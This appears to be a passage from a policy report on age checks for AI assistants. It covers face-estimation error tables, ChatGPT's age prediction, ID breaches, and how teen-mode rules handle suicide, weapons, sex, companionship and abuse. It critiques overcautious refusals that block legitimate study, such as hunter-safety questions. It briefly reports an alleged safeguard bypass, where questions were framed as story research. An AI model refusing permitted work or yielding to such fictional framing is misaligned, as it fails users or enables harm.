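| Signal from a phone or app store | An age band, usually based on what a parent entered | Families share devices or enter the wrong age |
| "Over 18" proof | A yes or no from an app on the user's phone | Some adults can't get the app, and others unlock it for a child |

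Asking users their age is easy but provides very little evidence of how old they are. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, ruled in January 2025 that stated age can't count as a highly effective check (Rijo 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*). Asking still has some use, because teenagers who answer honestly go straight into the teen mode.

Checking identity documents is the most accurate method. The checker reads the birth date and compares the photo with a live selfie, so a boy can't simply hold up his father's licence. But the checker then holds an image with a name and often a home address on it. Recent migrants, young people and Indigenous Australians are less likely to have official documents, according to *Part D Age Estimation* (2025), from the Australian government-funded Age Assurance Technology Trial. If a company treats everyone as a minor until they show a document,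 adults without one stay in the teen mode.

California's SB 1119 relies on device signals, which give an assistant's maker only the user's age band. The maker can still tell a 14-year-old from a 17-year-old if a parent entered the right band. Molly Buckley of EFF writes in Techdirt's *Age estimation stories* that California will require operating systems to sort users into such bands from January 2027. The signal is wrong when a child borrows a parent's tablet or gets an old phone that nobody has reset.

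An "over 18" proof reveals even less. A bank or government agency that already knows someone's age puts a digitally signed credential in a wallet app on their phone. When a website requests proof of age, the app confirms that the person is over 18 and proves that the issuer signed the credential, without giving a name or birth date. In the best designs, the issuer doesn't learn which site made the request, and the site can't link two visits by the same person. Someone still has to check a document or official record first. According to the Australian trial, face estimates are too uncertain to support such credentials.

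### How wrong face estimates are

Face-estimation software finds the face in an image, usually checks that a live person is in front of the camera, and estimates an age from patterns learned from photos of people of known age. Because the estimate is rough, services often set a "challenge age" above the legal limit. Under a common policy called Challenge 25, anyone who looks younger than 25 must prove another way that they are over 18.

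The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran six companies' algorithms on about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The table shows how often three of the algorithms judged people in the immigration-office photos to be 25 or older. Anyone judged 25 or older would have passed Challenge 25 without another check.

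| True age | Incode | Yoti | Neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3% | 7% | 29% |
| 17 | 5% | 11% | 35% |
| 18 | 6% | 16% | 38% |
| 19 | 11% | 24% | 43% |
| 20 | 17% | 33% | 47% |

For an age limit of 18, the top two rows show minors the software wrongly let through, and the other three show adults it rightly let through. A cautious setting mostly burdens young adults. Incode's algorithm was the best at stopping minors, but it would have sent 94% of 18-year-olds and 83% of 20-year-olds for a second check.

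Companies have submitted better software since. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 the lowest false positive rate under Challenge 25 was 1.7%, for an algorithm from the German company Dermalog. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings change with the ages tested, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold, so there is still no single best product.

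The Australian trial tested a harder distinction, between children under 16 and everyone else. It ran more than 27,000 face tests, most of them on school students. These are the combined results for six providers:

| True age | Accepted as 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |
| 19 | 94% |
| 20 | 96% |

In the trial, nearly three in four 15-year-olds passed as 16, and about one in seven 16-year-olds failed. The trial's text gives lower failure rates for 16- and 17-year-olds (8.5% and 2.6%) than its table (13.9% and 8.7%), with no explanation for the difference. The table also leaves out two providers because they performed so badly.

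Some critics distrust the trial as a whole. The British organisation that published the results certifies age checks, and the chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, resigned from the trial's advisory board over its preliminary report. But the trial's general conclusion was that age estimation can work in Australia, so the people running it had little reason to exaggerate these errors.

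Ofcom has said that current methods separate adults from minors reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. This makes it harder to loosen limits as children grow. A company that wants different rules for 13- and 17-year-olds would do better to get the age band from a parent or a device than to estimate it from a face.

### Differences by sex and skin tone

In NIST's 2024 tests, four of the six algorithms mistook girls for adults markedly more often than they did boys. Yoti's algorithm estimated that 19% of 17-year-old girls born in Eastern Europe were at least 25, compared with 0.3% of boys born there. Neurotechnology's was more often wrong about boys, and its results varied widely by region of birth. It estimated that 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa were 25 or older, compared with 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. An assistant that relied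 on such software would give many Black teenagers the adult version, even if the software's average error rate looked acceptable.

NIST used region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and didn't measure skin tone. The Age Assurance Technology Trial measured skin tone and found an average error of 2.6 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.0 years for people with the darkest. It called this difference acceptable because every group's error was close enough to the overall average. Average error is a weak test of fairness for an age limit because it doesn't show how often the software put someone on the wrong side of that limit. The trial acknowledged that it should examine those mistakes by skin tone too. It also reported lower accuracy for women and girls near the age limits, and it tested too few Indigenous Australians to establish how well the systems work for them.

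Even one person's estimated age can change from day to day. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself daily since 2000, in nearly the same pose each time. When Hanaoka and colleagues ran 1,991 of his portraits through the six algorithms, the estimates changed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years from one picture to the next, depending on the algorithm. All six also overestimated his age by years. A 17-year-old who fails a selfie check might therefore pass by trying again in a different room, unless the service limits attempts. The NIST tests didn't cover repeated attempts, make-up or disguises.

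### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI relies mainly on age prediction. It announced the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), where it put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, including privacy and freedom. The system began to reach ordinary users in January 2026. It uses the age of the account, the times of day someone is active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). A later OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about.

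Other companies could use more kinds of evidence. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E Age Inference* lists voter registration, school year, purchases and email records among the possible clues. Some of these are much stronger evidence than chat habits. A person on the electoral roll is almost certainly an adult, whereas someone who asks for help with algebra at four in the afternoon could be a pupil, a parent or a teacher.

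When OpenAI's system can't confidently estimate a user's age, it applies the teen mode. An adult wrongly placed in that mode can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, with a live selfie or a government document, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona sends OpenAI a birth date or an age estimate but not the images, which it deletes within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

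The selfie check is likely to work worst for the people who most often need it. A 19-year-old is harder to recognise as an adult than a 45-year-old, and probably also uses ChatGPT more like a teenager. In the Australian trial, Persona's average error ranged from 0.9 to 3.3 years, depending on the group tested. Some young adults will have to show a document to get the version of ChatGPT they are entitled to.

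Constantin reported that in October 2026 OpenAI strengthened the system to keep checking new signals, so it can move people into the teen mode later. An adult who has used ChatGPT for months may now get an email saying that the account has changed. Continuous checking should catch more teenagers who gave a false birth date, including some the system missed in their first week, but it also creates more chances to mistake an adult for a minor.

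OpenAI hasn't published an error rate. The only public figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, so at that rate about 12 million minors would get the adult version. The 12% figure predates the October changes.

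The 12% figure also doesn't count adults whom the system mistakes for minors. OpenAI could reduce that figure to zero by treating every user as a minor, so nobody can judge the system without knowing how many adults it misclassifies. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen mode who thought that verifying their age would invade their privacy. These complaints show that the error happens, but not how often.

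### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an assistant has 100 million accounts and 10% belong to minors. Its age-detection system correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These rates are invented, though the first is close to the reported one.

The system puts 9 million minors in the teen mode and misses 1 million. It also puts 4.5 million of the 90 million adults there. A third of the people in the teen mode are therefore adults, even though the system classifies 95% of adults correctly.

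In general, if m is the share of accounts that belong to minors, c the share of minors the system catches and f the share of adults it wrongly flags, then

share of adults in the teen mode = f(1 − m) ÷ [f(1 − m) + cm]

The share of adults in teen mode grows as minors become rarer among users. With the same error rates, if minors held only 2% of accounts on an assistant used mainly in offices, nearly three-quarters of the users in its teen mode would be adults.

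Age prediction typically gives each account a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it treats the user as a minor. The table uses the original 100 million accounts and adds invented results for a looser and a stricter setting.

| Setting | Minors caught | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults in the teen mode | Adults' share of the teen mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
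| Loose | 75% | 1% | 2.5 million | 0.9 million | 11% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
| Strict | 97% | 15% | 0.3 million | 13.5 million | 58% |

Moving from the loose setting to the middle one restricts about 2.4 more adults for each additional minor caught. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one restricts about 13 more adults for each additional minor. Real data on face-based age estimates show the same trade-off. When NIST raised the challenge age for Yoti's algorithm from 25 to 31, the weighted share of minors who passed fell from 2.9% to 0.3%, but the share of adults who needed a second check rose from 8.2% to 19.9%.

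The best setting depends on what the teen mode does. If it only declines sexual role play and offers a crisis line more readily, a company can reasonably choose the strict setting, because most adults wrongly placed in the mode would hardly notice. If it also withholds medical facts, 13.5 million adults would lose access to them. The company would then have a strong reason to loosen the setting, which would leave more minors without the crisis protections. This compromise is necessary only because one mode contains both kinds of measure.

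Letting adults appeal reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. If half of the 4.5 million misplaced adults verified their age, 2.25 million would remain in the teen mode, and the other 2.25 million would have sent an image of their face or a document to a company they may never have heard of.

### Evasion under Australia's social media ban

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s is the largest test so far of age checks that children have a strong reason to defeat. Buckley, writing on Techdirt, says most young people there can still get onto social media, citing research from the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, which found more than 60% of Australian children still using it. Buckley's organization, EFF, campaigns against such bans, so she has chosen her evidence to make a case. But the foundation campaigns for stronger online protection, and its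 finding still supports her claim.

A high rate of continued use doesn't show how the children kept their access. Some may have lied about their age or had help from a parent. Others may have passed a face check without cheating, as most 15-year-olds did in the government's own trial, or used platforms that never checked their age. Each of these problems has a different remedy. Stricter document checks, for example, would do little about parents who help.

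Teenagers could probably get round a restriction on one assistant even more easily than one on a social network. A boy who leaves a social network loses contact with his friends there, but he can put the same question to another chatbot and lose only his old conversations. Adults behave in a similar way. Lang and colleagues (2025) found that in US states that required age checks for pornography, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a leading site that didn't comply rose by 48%. If only the careful assistants check ages, some teenagers will end up using careless ones.

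### Breaches of identity data

In September 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that a criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, including that of Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Defense Department, for $100. Mike Masnick recounts in Techdirt's *Age assurance stories* that Krebs traced the images to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks identity documents for thousands of businesses. The sellers boasted that they had been copying new records for over a year. Nearly 400,000 more licences appeared within 24 hours of the disclosure, and the FBI opened an inquiry.

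Masnick concludes that no safe form of age verification exists. The IDScan.net breach supports the narrower claim that collecting licence scans is risky. Many of the scans seem to have come from car-hire desks and cannabis shops, where customers would have had to show a licence regardless of any internet law. A website that receives only a device signal or an "over 18" proof also has no licence scans that could be stolen. But IDScan.net sells online age checks too, and its security certificates didn't stop the theft.

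The case also shows the limits of deleting images quickly. Persona's seven-day rule would leave a thief who broke in once with only a week's images, but it would not protect against one who copied each image on arrival, as IDScan.net's attackers apparently did.

A smaller breach in October 2025 is closer to ChatGPT's arrangement. The chat service Discord said about 70,000 users might have had photos of their identity documents exposed through an outside contractor. The contractor had the photos because it handled appeals about users' ages, so the people at risk included adults who had tried to show they weren't children.

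### What identification does to sensitive questions

People may also avoid asking a question if they have to identify themselves first, even if no data leaks. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013. Reading those articles was legal, and nobody had asked the readers for their names. A request for a passport would probably deter more people, especially those with something to fear. An immigrant without legal status might not ask about her rights at work if she had to upload a document first.

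OpenAI's arrangement is better than a passport check by the assistant itself, because Persona doesn't need the conversations and OpenAI doesn't receive the document. But most users won't read the help page that explains this, and those who do have to trust both companies. The Australian trial's preliminary findings give some reason for caution, because some providers were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age (Biometric Update).

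Age prediction does not require identity documents, but it also has a chilling effect. Conversation topics are among the signals it uses, so a 20-year-old might reasonably wonder whether asking about acne or a first boyfriend will move her into the teen mode. A 15-year-old might fear that asking about emergency contraception will reveal her age. OpenAI could reassure both by publishing a list of subjects it never uses to estimate age, starting with health.

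Identification carries the most risk for minors and does not benefit them. An adult who uploads a licence gets fuller answers, but a teenager who uploads one still gets restricted answers and has revealed her identity to another company.

### Safeguards for every user

Some protections need no age check because they are good for adults too. In the illustrative calculation, giving everyone competent crisis replies would protect the 1 million missed minors as well as the 90 million adults. An assistant also doesn't need to know a user's age to avoid encouraging starvation or claiming to be human.

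OpenAI already applies some safeguards to everyone. In October 2026 it decided that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including how attackers got their weapons, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". That avoids mistakes about age, but it also restricts historians and reporters who could easily prove they are adults. Applying a safeguard to everyone is fair only if it would be justified for an adult. Otherwise a company that can't identify minors ends up limiting adults to what is suitable for children, which the Supreme Court rejected for the internet in *Reno*.

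Sexual role play is the clearest case for keeping an age check, since adults may have it and minors shouldn't. OpenAI had planned to offer erotic chat to adults in early 2026. Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, partly because minors would get round the protections, and in March the company postponed it indefinitely (The Decoder). Without this feature, a minor mistaken for an adult is exposed to less. If OpenAI launches it, the company could require proof of age for that feature only.

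## Topics on which protection and access to information conflict

A company that asks for proof of age only before erotic chat assumes, plausibly, that age matters more for some requests than for others. Requests about suicide, contraception, guns, companionship or abuse at home are harder to classify, because each can involve information that a minor badly needs.

### Suicide and self-harm

A 15-year-old writing a story for English class about a boy who kills himself might ask an assistant for help with the last scene. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT should help an adult with such a story, though by default it shouldn't give anyone instructions for suicide. According to the security company Malwarebytes, which covered his post, ChatGPT shouldn't discuss suicide with teenagers even for creative writing. There is reason to be suspicious of such requests, since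 Adam Raine's parents allege that he got past ChatGPT's safeguards by presenting his questions as research for a story.

Research suggests that talking about suicide is much safer when the method is left out. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of media reports on celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by about 13% after the reports. When the reports described the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. Gould and colleagues (2005) gave 2,342 US high-school students a mental health survey and included questions about suicide for a random half. Those students were no more distressed or suicidal afterwards than the rest. In a later review of randomised trials, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022) found that stories about people who had come through a crisis slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable readers.

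The percentages may not carry over from a front page to a private conversation. Still, the evidence favours an assistant helping the boy with his story, leaving out the method and asking whether any of the story is about him. Refusing to discuss suicide at all would also withhold discussion that doesn't describe a method, which seems harmless. Nothing in the research suggests that describing a method is safe for adults.

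Supporters of stricter defaults would want a crisis line in the first reply. Supporters of evolving capacities would check on a 13-year-old more closely than on a 17-year-old. Parents who could choose might switch off the subject, but few would want to switch off the crisis line too. All three groups could accept a scene that leaves out the method. Librarians who defend equal access might not, because they would lend the boy a novel that describes a method. Their disagreement is about the reply itself, and the evidence is against them.

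### Sexual health, orientation and gender identity

A girl who asks about emergency contraception needs an answer quickly, because it works only within days of sex. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether ChatGPT gives this information to teenagers as readily as to adults.

People who oppose giving minors information about contraception often fear that it encourages sex. Kohler, Manhart and Lafferty (2008) examined a national survey of American teenagers and found that those whose sex education covered contraception were no more likely to have had sex than those who had no sex education, and less likely to have been involved in a pregnancy. Schools that teach contraception differ in other ways from schools that don't, so the lessons may not explain all of the difference in pregnancies.

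Randomised trials give firmer evidence, but the results are less favourable. Polis and colleagues (2007) pooled trials in which some women received emergency contraception in advance. These women took it sooner after sex and had no more unprotected sex than the others, but they had no fewer pregnancies. The evidence that access does no harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers pregnancy rates across a population. The effect on population rates hardly matters, however, to a girl who has one day left to use emergency contraception.

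Teenagers who wonder whether they are gay have fewer people to ask. Mitchell and colleagues (2014) surveyed 5,542 internet users aged 13 to 18 and found that 78% of gay and lesbian respondents had looked for sexual health information online, compared with 19% of heterosexual respondents. The gay and lesbian respondents were also more likely to say they had nobody else to ask. An assistant that tells a boy with this question how other people came to understand their feelings gives him no information he could use to hurt himself.

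Medical treatment for gender dysphoria, distress at a mismatch between one's body and one's sense of being male or female, needs a more careful answer because experts disagree about it. The Cass Review (2024), commissioned by England's health service, judged the evidence for the benefits of puberty blockers weak, while major American medical associations support access to treatment. If a 14-year-old asks what puberty blockers do, an accurate reply has to include both positions, as it would for an adult.

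Three of the four positions lead to much the same reply about emergency contraception: the names of the pills, the time limits, where to buy them and a suggestion to talk to a pharmacist. Supporters of stricter defaults might insist on a pharmacist's advice, while librarians might leave that optional. Under parental choice, the assistant would withhold these facts from the daughter whose parents want her to ask them. It could still tell her that her parents have switched off the subject and that a pharmacist can help today. Some parents would regard even that as going behind their backs, but without it the time limit could pass before she finds the courage to ask them.

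### OpenAI's rule on weapons and security systems

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would limit what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) gives the fullest account. The limits cover practical information about weapons and security systems "that could be misused", even if nothing suggests that the teenager means harm. Teenagers can still ask how to prevent or calm violence, look for support, or get help reaching a trusted adult. OpenAI expected to begin introducing the changes within weeks.

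ChatGPT already had rules against helping anyone plan violence, and it limited help that might lead a teenager to a weapon, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). The new weapons rule for teenagers therefore mostly affects those who show no sign of planning violence.

In an earlier statement on violence, OpenAI wrote, "We assume the best of our users", and described taking action when it detected possible planning. It still roughly follows that approach with adults: if an adult's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT is to become more guarded about information that could be misused. But OpenAI said in October that it was "working to apply those stricter limits" to anyone it predicts is under 18, with or without such signs. A teenager who has never mentioned violence, or an adult whom the age-prediction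 system mistakes for a teenager, would then face limits that other adults face only after showing warning signs.

OpenAI had reasons to add protections for teenagers. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that families of victims of a school shooting in British Columbia sued the company earlier in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit. OpenAI also reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many cases involved teenagers or whether any of those teenagers had asked ChatGPT about weapons.

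### A 16-year-old preparing for a hunter safety course

Suppose a 16-year-old girl wants to hunt deer with her uncle. Most US states require new hunters to pass a safety course, which many people take in their early teens. A federal tax on guns and ammunition helps pay for these courses. She asks ChatGPT to help her study for hers. No course covers the last two questions in the table, but another teenager could ask them in the same tone.

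| Question | On the course? | Could the answer be misused? | A sensible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I unload a bolt-action rifle safely? | Yes | Barely | The steps, with the muzzle pointed in a safe direction |
| How do I know which cartridge fits? | Yes | Slightly | Match it to the marking on the barrel, because a wrong one can burst the gun |
| How far can a bullet travel if I miss? | Yes | In principle | More than a mile, so never shoot without a solid backstop |
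| Where should I aim at a deer? | Yes | Barely | The heart and lungs, so that it dies quickly |
| How do I open my uncle's gun safe without the code? | No | Yes | Decline, and suggest asking him |
| How could someone get a rifle past school security? | No | Yes | Refuse, and treat the question as a warning sign |

A literal reading of OpenAI's rule could cover all six, because each answer is practical and someone determined enough could misuse nearly any fact about a rifle. A narrow reading covers only the last two. OpenAI has not published a definition that settles which reading is right. If the company gives the phrase to a classifier without examples, ChatGPT may explain hunting ethics and the history of deer management to the girl but not tell her how to unload a rifle.

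Studies of school attacks support the narrow reading. The US Secret Service (2019) examined 41 attacks on American schools between 2008 and 2017. The attackers used guns in 25 of these, and in 19 of those cases the gun came from the home of a parent or another close relative. In about half of the shootings, the gun was easy to reach or not properly secured. These attackers needed access to a gun, and a lesson on matching cartridges would have added little. Some teenagers may have given up because they didn't know how to use a gun, and a study of completed attacks would not include them. But anyone who lives in a house with a rifle can learn the basics from a free course manual.

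Gun locks also protect teenagers from harming themselves. Grossman and colleagues (2005) compared homes where a young person had died or been injured in a suicide attempt or accident involving a gun with similar gun-owning homes where this hadn't happened. Families in the homes without such an incident were more likely to keep their guns locked and unloaded. Careful families may differ in other ways too, but the finding fits the wider evidence that delay prevents suicides. OpenAI therefore has a good case for refusing to help a 16-year-old open a gun safe, even when she sounds cheerful, and an adult relative such as her uncle can still give her the code.

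The case for withholding safety instruction is much weaker. Kjærvik and Bushman (2023) showed children aged 8 to 12 a one-minute video about either gun safety or car safety. A week later, the children played in pairs in a room where the researchers had hidden two real, disabled handguns. About 39% of those who had seen the gun video touched a gun, compared with 67% of those who had seen the car video. The study shows that telling young people about guns can make them more careful. It doesn't prove that a rifle lesson helps a 16-year-old, because these children were younger than ChatGPT's users and the video taught them to leave guns alone.

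The right answer also depends on where the child is. If she has found a pistol in a drawer at a friend's house, ChatGPT should tell her to leave it, get out of the room and fetch an adult. It shouldn't teach her to check whether the pistol is loaded. A 30-year-old who has never held a gun should get nearly the same advice.

Supporters of OpenAI's rule can reply that anyone can claim to be taking a hunting course, and that an assistant can't see whether an instructor is in the room. This argument is strong for the gun safe, where a liar gains something dangerous, but weak for unloading a rifle, because a liar would learn how to make a gun safer. Supporters can also defend 18 as the dividing line because federal law bars licensed dealers from selling rifles to anyone younger. But the law doesn't bar a 16-year-old from learning to use a rifle, and in most states she may hunt with one.

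A girl revising for a state-approved exam would lose only a modest amount of convenience if an assistant refused to help, because she has a manual and an instructor. Yet OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* argues for letting teenagers use ChatGPT largely because nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. She is a good example of the user the company has in mind.

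All four positions can support the sensible replies in the table. A librarian would give the girl the hunting manual without asking why she wanted it. Supporters of evolving capacities would answer a 16-year-old fully and tell a six-year-old only to keep away from guns. Many supporters of stricter defaults would also answer, with a reminder to practise only under supervision. Parents who hate guns might want the assistant to refuse, but a refusal would baffle parents who hunt.

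They differ mostly on who sets the limits. Under the October rule, OpenAI does, and ChatGPT's parental controls include no setting for hunting, so a parent who has signed the girl up for the course can't tell ChatGPT to help her study for it. Supporters of parental choice can fairly object to that, even if OpenAI turns out to interpret its rule narrowly.

### The limits on past attacks

On the same day, OpenAI announced limits on what ChatGPT says about past mass attacks, to adults as well as minors. ChatGPT will leave out how attackers got their weapons, and it will no longer reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. Constantin notes that people can still ask how an attack affected its victims and their community, and how to recognise warning signs.

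The evidence that attacks inspire other attacks is mixed. Towers and colleagues (2015) found that school shootings and mass killings in the United States clustered in time, with a raised risk for about 13 days after each one. Lankford and Tomek (2018) found no short-term clustering of mass killings beyond what chance would produce. The evidence for slower imitation is better, since several school attackers had studied the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School in detail. Many mass shooters are adults, so a limit for teenagers alone would miss much of the danger.

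This second rule is easier to defend than the one on weapons because it specifies what ChatGPT will leave out. A 16-year-old writing about Columbine can predict which questions will get a full answer, and so can her history teacher.

OpenAI could write the weapons rule the same way. It could prohibit help with opening someone else's gun safe, buying a gun illegally, hiding one and getting past a school's security, and state that safe handling, storage and hunting are allowed topics. Most of the prohibited help would be as dangerous if given to a 25-year-old, so the company would need a separate reason for each limit that applied only to teenagers. For example, apprentice locksmiths have a legitimate use for some information about safes whether they are 17 or 19, but far fewer 17-year-olds are apprentice locksmiths, and far more live in a house where somebody else holds the code to the safe.

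### Romantic role play and companionship

Suppose a 14-year-old girl asks an assistant to pretend to be her boyfriend, and her friend asks how to tell a boy that she likes him. The friend wants advice, and any assistant should give it. The first girl wants a relationship, or at least an imitation of one, so she loses no information if the assistant declines.

ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* reports that OpenAI's models are supposed to decline certain requests from teenagers, even when the requests are fictional, historical or educational. ChatGPT reminds teenagers to take a break once they have used it for 90 minutes within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs.

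Very little research on companion chatbots involves minors. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app for adults, and 3% said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. That is about 30 people, which is important, but they were judging the app's effect on themselves and the study had no comparison group. This evidence is not enough to conclude that a lonely 14-year-old needs a romantic chatbot.

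Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two versions of a chatbot's reply to an ordinary social problem. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend, and in the other it stated plainly that it was a machine. More children preferred the friendly version, and those who did reported more stress and anxiety and worse relationships with family and friends. But the children rated the two versions about equally helpful, which suggests that a company can make an assistant less intimate without children finding its advice less useful. The children read transcripts rather than chatting, so the study can't show what months of use would do.

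The four positions are closer together on romantic chatbots than on any other subject except abuse. Library ethics gives a child a claim to books and answers, but not to romantic conversation. Supporters of stricter defaults and supporters of children's rights both worry about manipulation. Some parents might allow a romantic chatbot, but parents' authority over their children has always had limits.

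Protection and access to information conflict more over companionship without romance. A 16-year-old autistic boy might rehearse small talk with a friendly character before a school trip, which a strict rule against human characters would prevent. His evolving capacities would count in favour of allowing this, and so would a parent's approval. He would be using the character for a specific purpose, which is different from a chatbot telling a child it missed her. An assistant could play another pupil for ten minutes, then step out of the role and ask how he thought it went.

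OpenAI restricts fiction for minors too much. An assistant can write a love scene between two characters that is suitable for a 15-year-old reader without speaking as her lover. A ban on romantic roleplay that covers educational prompts probably also stops her from rehearsing Juliet with the assistant. She would be speaking Shakespeare's lines, so it is hard to see what the ban protects her from in that case.

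### A child who reports abuse and asks for secrecy

OpenAI lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the subjects on which its models should take extra care with teenagers. That category fits a boy who is hiding his drinking better than a 13-year-old girl who tells the assistant that her stepfather comes into her room at night and asks it to promise not to tell anyone, because she is hiding what somebody else does to her. An assistant that treats the two secrets alike may lecture her when she needs to hear that it isn't her fault.

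London and colleagues (2005) reviewed surveys of adults who had been sexually abused as children and found that only about a third had told anyone at the time. An AI assistant may be the first to hear about the abuse, and a refusal or a canned warning could keep a child from seeking help again.

People who work with abused children broadly agree that whoever hears a first disclosure should stay calm, take the child seriously, tell her she was right to speak, and not promise to keep it secret. They also advise against pressing for details, because leading questions can distort a child's memory and give a defence lawyer a way to attack her account later. An assistant that keeps a conversation going by asking question after question is badly suited to this. It should ask whether she is safe now and leave further questions to a trained interviewer.

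The assistant can't honestly promise secrecy, because people at OpenAI may read conversations that its software flags. A truthful reply would tell her that the assistant won't contact her family itself, that staff might see the chat, and that a child-abuse helpline can explain what would happen if she told them. Childline, the British helpline for children, similarly keeps most calls confidential and explains when it would have to tell someone, such as when a child's life is in danger.

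An alert to a parent could endanger a girl whose stepfather is abusing her. Disclosing abuse doesn't trigger an alert, but she may also write that she wants to die, which does. If the alert goes to her mother's phone, her stepfather may see it. The staff who review the chat should have to check for abuse at home before they send an alert.

It is harder to decide whether the company should tell the authorities. American teachers and doctors must report suspected abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report sexual images of children and some forms of exploitation, but it doesn't generally require them to report what a child writes about her home. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might inform the authorities of "imminent harm" but had not clearly defined the term. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026,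 adds a tool for detecting abuse images, help for investigators, and measures to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. The image tool would not detect a girl's written description of her stepfather.

Automatic reporting would protect some children who would never have called a helpline. It would also produce mistaken reports, since the company may not know who is typing or where they live, and it could teach other children to keep quiet. If a child is in immediate danger, the company should act on what it knows. Otherwise, it seems better to help her contact someone who can follow her case, and to offer that help again if she comes back. Under New York's twelve-hour limit on using what a minor has disclosed, she might have to tell the assistant everything again.

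Nobody defending any of the four positions would want the assistant to send the girl back to her stepfather for permission. Parents' authority rests on the assumption that they protect the child, which does not hold in her home. Librarians would stress her confidentiality, children's-rights lawyers would stress her right to protection and to a say in what happens next, and supporters of stricter defaults would want a quick referral. All of them could accept the same first reply. They would disagree about what to do when she refuses the helpline and somebody has to decide whether her refusal is final.

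### Facts, enabling detail and the manner of the relationship

In these examples, a company can restrict facts that people use to understand their situation, details that help someone do harm, or the way an assistant relates to its user. The table applies these three kinds of limit to each subject, based on the evidence above.

| Subject | Facts | Detail that enables harm | Manner of the relationship |
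|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Give everyone warning signs and treatments | Withhold methods from everyone | Never encourage anyone's wish to die |
| Sex and identity | Give everyone accurate health information | Withhold ways to coerce or drug a partner from everyone | No sexual role play with minors |
| Weapons | Give everyone safe handling and storage | Withhold ways to break into gun safes or evade school security from nearly everyone | Never rehearse an attack with anyone |
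| Companionship | Give everyone advice on relationships | Withhold ways to stalk or manipulate someone from everyone | No romance with minors |
| Abuse | Tell everyone what abuse is and who can help | Withhold ways to groom a child or hide abuse from everyone | Be honest with everyone about secrecy |

Only two of the fifteen entries mention minors, and both concern the manner of the relationship. A third, on gun safes and school security, makes allowances for locksmiths and guards, whose job is more relevant than their age. For most of these requests, then, what someone asks for matters more than how old they are. OpenAI already takes this approach to some extent. The online-safety group ConnectSafely points out that OpenAI's usage policies forbid, for users of every age, content that promotes self-harm, eating disorders, sexual exploitation or violence.

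Age still affects how an assistant should give a fact. A seven-year-old who asks where babies come from needs a different explanation than a 15-year-old does, and the only thing an assistant should tell a child that young about a pistol is to leave it alone. But these are differences in wording and order, and they matter far less between 15 and 18 than between 7 and 15.

A fact and an enabling detail are sometimes hard to tell apart. Drug companies print a painkiller's maximum dose on the packet to prevent poisoning, but a suicidal reader can use it to learn what dose becomes dangerous. An assistant should give the printed limit to someone with a headache, and respond to the crisis if the conversation has been about wanting to die. The user's age doesn't help the assistant decide which response to give.

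Harmless facts can also become dangerous through the way a chatbot relates to a user. If Mathias Habib's family is right about how ChatGPT used Marcus Aurelius, each sentence about the emperor might still have been accurate, and a list of forbidden details would have flagged none of them. To detect this kind of harm, a company has to review whole conversations, which means more monitoring of what people write in private. Librarians would object to that monitoring whatever the user's age.
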